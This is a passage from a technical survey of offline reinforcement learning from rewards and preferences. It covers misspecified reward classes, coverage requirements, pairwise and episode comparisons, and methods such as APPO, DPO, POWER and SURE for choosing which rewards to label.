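Suppose a prompt has a common answer with a true reward of 0.6 and a rare one, 1% of the record, with a true reward of 0.4. The best candidate in the class gives the common answer the correct reward but gives the rare one 0.7. Its root mean square error is √(0.01 × 0.3²) = 0.03. A learner given this number subtracts about 0.30 from the rare answer's reward and almost nothing from the common one's, so it correctly chooses the common answer. A learner that assumes realizability penalizes only for sampling error, so as the data grow, its penalty vanishes and it chooses the rare answer. Similarly, in the overlooked episode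 in the narrow dataset, more records of the same kind reduced the learner's uncertainty enough that it followed false labels.

Lee and colleagues note that ε_app never exceeds 2F² + 2R_max², which is 4 when F and R_max are both 1. A developer can err on the safe side by basing the penalty on this bound, but the penalty then outweighs any difference in reward unless the answers are about equally common, so the learner gives the most common answer. Computing the penalty also requires π_ref, which a developer knows if a language model produced the answers but usually not if people did.

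### Errors shared by every answer to a prompt

Misspecification can mislead least squares even when it affects all answers to a prompt equally and so never changes which answer is best. For example, one prompt may be easier than another, or its raters more generous, and the class may be unable to represent that difference. Lee and colleagues state their upper bounds for this case, where the true reward is a candidate from the class plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt.

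Their example has two equally frequent prompts and two answers. The first answer is better by 1/8 on both prompts.

| | First answer: reward (share of the prompt's records) | Second answer: reward (share of the prompt's records) |
|---|---|---|
| Generous prompt | 0.875 (25%) | 0.75 (75%) |
| Strict prompt | 0.125 (75%) | 0 (25%) |
| Average over all records | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

The second answer has the higher average only because most of its ratings come from the generous prompt, as in Simpson's paradox. The class contains two candidates, neither of which depends on the prompt. One assigns the answers rewards of 1/8 and 0, which is the right difference, and the other assigns them their overall average ratings. The second candidate fits the ratings better (a mean squared error of 0.105 against 0.281), so least squares picks it and the greedy learner loses 1/8 on every prompt. With 100 prompts,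 the probability of this is above 99.9%, and it rises with more data. Poor coverage does not cause the failure, since the best policy's coverage coefficient is only 2.67.

Fitting differences between ratings, instead of the ratings themselves, solves the problem. For every prompt with at least two rated answers, the learner compares the predicted difference in reward with the recorded one, so any part of the reward that the answers share cancels out. In the example, one prompt with both answers recorded is enough to identify the right candidate. For finite classes, the bound on m² for this pairwise method has no ε_app term.

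Pairwise fitting can do worse than fitting absolute ratings directly, because it discards information in the ratings and learns little when the data rarely contain two answers to the same prompt that differ in the relevant way. In simulations with linear rewards, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary least squares did better when the reward class contained the true reward and such pairs were rare, but the pairwise method overtook it as the prompt-specific term grew. They also fitted simple reward models to answers from a small Llama model, using three existing reward models as stand-ins for the true reward. The pairwise method had lower regret for all three with 64 or more rated answers per prompt, and its regret was 10% to 24% lower with 512.

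### Can a learner avoid the multiplication?

Differencing removes only errors that all answers to a prompt share. If the class misjudges particular answers, the multiplication by coverage is unavoidable in the worst case. For any coverage C of at least 2 and any small enough ε_app, Lee and colleagues construct a family of problems in which every learner, on at least one member, has an average regret of at least

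(1/48) · ( √(C · ε_app) + R_max √(C log₂K / N) ).

The learner may use any method and may return a policy that no candidate would recommend. The first term comes from prompts on which every candidate rates two answers equally, although the second is truly better or worse by √(2C · ε_app). The second answer appears in only a share 1/C of the records, so this large error adds little to the average error. Whether it is better or worse varies from prompt to prompt, and there are so many prompts that the data contain little information about each one. The number of prompts grows with the dataset, so the theorem does not rule out a learner memorising the right answers in one fixed problem. The constant is also small. For C = 101 and ε_app = 0.0001, the first term is 0.002, far below the upper limit of 0.28.

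A learner can do better if the misspecification is small everywhere and not just on average. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy showed in 2024, as Lee and colleagues report, that ordinary regression can multiply even a uniformly small error when the data distribution differs from the distribution that matters. Their method, disagreement-based regression, avoids this. This result is compatible with the hard problems above, where the largest error on any answer is √(2C · ε_app), or 0.14 for the same numbers, and the unavoidable regret is of the same order. Coverage matters because a small average error can hide a large error on rare answers. For the same reason, a reward model with a small average error can cause the best-of-N method that Huang and colleagues analysed to pick a bad answer.

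### Comparisons of whole episodes

In longer tasks, people often compare complete episodes, such as two attempts by a robot or two long conversations. The data must meet much stricter requirements when learning from these comparisons than when learning from a reward for every step.

The earlier two-step task shows why. Actions a and c earn 1, and b and d earn 1 − η. Half the recorded episodes go "a, then d" and the other half go "b, then c". The best route, "a, then c", is not in the record, but each of its actions appears in half the episodes, so its per-step coverage coefficient is 2. If every step's reward is recorded, a learner can identify a and c as the better actions and combine them. Comparisons of whole episodes don't allow this, because both recorded routes return 2 − η and each is equally likely to be preferred. The preferences would be just as evenly split if b and d earned 1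 and a and c earned 1 − η, which would make "a, then c" the worst route, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, for any per-step coverage coefficient C above 1 and any horizon H of at least two steps, every learner has some problem on which its loss is at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1, however many comparisons it has. Learning depends on coverage of whole episodes, meaning how often the data contain each episode relative to how often the target policy produces it. If the per-step coefficient is C, the episode coefficient can be as large as C^H.

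They measure coverage through the reward class, which can soften this requirement. For a candidate r̃, let e(τ) = r(τ) − r̃(τ) be the amount by which it underrates episode τ. The coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates, of

( E_target[e(τ)] − E_ref[e(τ)] ) / √( E_data[ (e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹))² ] ),

or zero if that is negative. Here τ⁰ and τ¹ are the two episodes of a recorded comparison, and "ref" is a reference distribution, usually that of the recorded episodes. The ratio is large if some candidate predicts the recorded comparisons well and yet badly underrates the target policy. In the two-step task it is infinite for a class that contains both of the rewards described, but not necessarily for a class that excludes the false one.

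The choice of class can greatly change how many comparisons are needed. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two actions each, the actions do not affect what comes next, and the recorded policy chooses by flipping a fair coin. Any fixed sequence of actions then has a per-step coefficient of 2 but makes up only about one in a million episodes. If the class contains every possible function of a whole episode, the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is about 724. If the class contains only rewards that add up a separate number for each step, the coefficient is at most √10, or about 3.2. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so the restriction reduces that factor from about 524,000 to at most 10. This reduction is valid only if the true reward is also a sum of separate numbers for each step.

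Their algorithm keeps every candidate that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one does. It then chooses the policy whose advantage over the reference is largest under the least favourable of these candidates. Subtracting the reference is necessary because comparisons never fix the reward of a single episode. If the class contains the true reward, the loss relative to any covered policy is at most a constant times

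(coefficient) · κ · √( log(size of the class / δ) / N ),

where N is the number of comparisons. The factor κ measures how little a choice reveals when one episode is clearly better. If returns range from 0 to 1, κ is about 5 in the Bradley–Terry model. If they range from 0 to 10, it is about 22,000, because people almost always choose the much better episode and their choices no longer show how much better it is.

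Comparing single actions avoids the need to cover whole episodes. A person compares two actions in the same state by how well things would go if the best policy took over afterwards. In the two-step task, such a person would prefer a to b directly. Zhan and colleagues then require the data to cover only the states and actions that the best policy visits, and every alternative action to have some chance of appearing in the comparisons. They also assume that near-ties between actions are rare. The harder requirement may be that the judges must know how the best policy would continue.

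### An algorithm that is practical to run

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm must search all plausible rewards for every candidate policy, which is infeasible for neural networks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces this search with a game between a policy and a value function, much as ATAC does for ordinary rewards. The algorithm, APPO, first fits a reward to the comparisons. It then trains the value function to make the policy look worse than the recorded behaviour, but penalises it, with weight λ, when the differences it implies between recorded episodes disagree with the fitted reward.

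APPO's guarantee still requires the strong assumptions: the reward class must contain the true reward, two further classes must contain the true transitions and the value functions of all policies, and the data must cover the best policy's whole episodes with some finite coefficient C_TR. The parameter λ must also exceed C_TR, which a designer does not normally know. To come within ε of the best policy, APPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C_TR² κ² H / ε², which matches the earlier algorithm. It needs more unlabelled episodes than that algorithm, because their number grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons and up to sixteen times as many unlabelled episodes, although unlabelled episodes are usually easy to collect.

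Kang and Oh tested APPO on the eight Meta-World datasets from the listwise study, where the quality of the reward affects the results. The comparisons were between 25-step segments, and a program labeled them using the true reward. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 54% of the time on average. IQL succeeded 49% of the time with a reward model fitted to comparisons and 86% with the true rewards. Results varied widely by task. In pressing a button behind a wall, APPO succeeded 64% of the time and IQL with the fitted reward less than 1%, but in sweeping an object, APPO succeeded 27% of the time and IQL 87%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised APPO's average only to 56%, so a shortage of comparisons does not seem to explain most of the remaining gap between APPO and IQL with the true rewards.

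### Answers that won their only comparison

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons. It defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways DPO and related methods can go wrong when the data covers some answers poorly.

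A poor answer may win the only comparison in which it appears, since in the Bradley–Terry model an answer whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time. Training then makes the poor answer more likely, and the data contain no other comparison of it that could correct this. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a problem with three answers and rewards between 0 and 1 in which DPO and three similar methods lose more than 0.15 in reward with probability at least about 10%, however large the dataset is. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point does not prevent this, because the penalty depends on how likely the starting model is to give an answer, not on how often the data contain it. In the example, the starting model gives all three answers equally often.

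Conversely, a good answer that the starting model already favours may lose the only comparison it appears in, and training then makes the model worse.

Their method, POWER, addresses the poor answers that win by chance. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons, with a bonus for keeping the answers varied. This reduces to a single training objective, which compares the two answers' log-probabilities per token and adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen answers. An answer that won one comparison in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of the added term, so answers that won many comparisons dominate it. If the reward class contains the true reward, POWER's shortfall relative to any policy that the comparisons cover shrinks with 1/√N, where coverage is measured by a coefficient like that of Zhan and colleagues.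 In the three-answer problem, POWER finds the best available policy once the added term's weight exceeds roughly 4.7/N.

POWER does not protect a good answer that lost its only comparison. In the second example, POWER loses more than 0.2, which is consistent with its guarantee because the data barely cover the best answer. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore also adjust the labels during training, so that each label drifts towards the value at which it would stop changing the model. The labels of rarely compared pairs reach that value before they have changed the model much, so the model learns people's choices mainly from frequently compared pairs. This works only if the starting model is more trustworthy than a few comparisons.

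They trained Llama-3-8B on about 7,000 comparisons and measured how often an automated judge preferred its answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusting for length. The win rate was 18.5% with DPO, 29.6% with POWER, and 31.5% with both POWER and the adjusted labels. Most of the gain came from POWER, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from better handling of answers that the data covers thinly.

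### Which rewards are worth labelling

If labels are expensive, a designer can choose which recorded steps to label. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for offline data with no rewards. The designer can obtain the rewards at a fixed number of states, and the learner treats every other reward as zero or as the lowest possible value. Trying every selection quickly becomes infeasible, since there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 states out of 50. Repeatedly adding the state that most improves the resulting policy needs at most 500 trials for this example, and this method often came close to the best selection. But each trial requires the true return of a policy, which an offline designer may be unable to measure.

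Chaudhari and colleagues therefore also tested simple rules, such as labelling the most visited states or those that lead to the most promising state found so far. How well each rule worked depended strongly on the task. The most useful labels guided the agent along the best path or helped it recover after leaving that path. In the five-state problem only the first kind exists, because an agent that has turned right cannot return.

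*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) derives a similar preference from a bound. The designer keeps the labels and fits a pessimistic reward model to them. Of the two terms in the bound described earlier, the labels can reduce only the one for uncertainty about the reward, which is

(2α / (1 − γ)) · √( E_best[σ(s, a)²] ),

where σ is the model's uncertainty about a step, α sets the width of the confidence interval, and the average runs over the steps that the best policy visits. Uncertainty elsewhere does not enter, so labels on steps that tell the learner nothing about the best policy's path are wasted.

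If the model stores a separate reward for each state-action pair, σ² is 1/(n + 1) after n labels (with the standard amount of regularisation). One more label then reduces the average by

d(s, a) / ((n + 1)(n + 2)),

where d is the share of time that the best policy spends on that pair. The first label on a step with a share of 10% reduces it by 0.05, and the eleventh by less than 0.001. By then, a first label on a step with a share of only 1% is worth more, at 0.005.

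The best policy is unknown, so the proposed method, SURE, uses the current policy to guide which steps to label. It favours steps where the reward is still uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable, then retrains and chooses again. In experiments on several tasks, SURE needed few labels to perform nearly as well as training on fully labelled data.

These calculations assume that the reward class contains the true reward. The uncertainty σ measures only the amount of labelled data in each direction, so it falls towards zero as labels are added, even when every candidate is wrong. In the example with the generous and the strict prompt, labelling more answers in the same proportions as the recorded data makes least squares more certain to choose the wrong candidate. Two labels are enough to find the right one if they are for both answers to the same prompt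 and the learner fits the difference between them.
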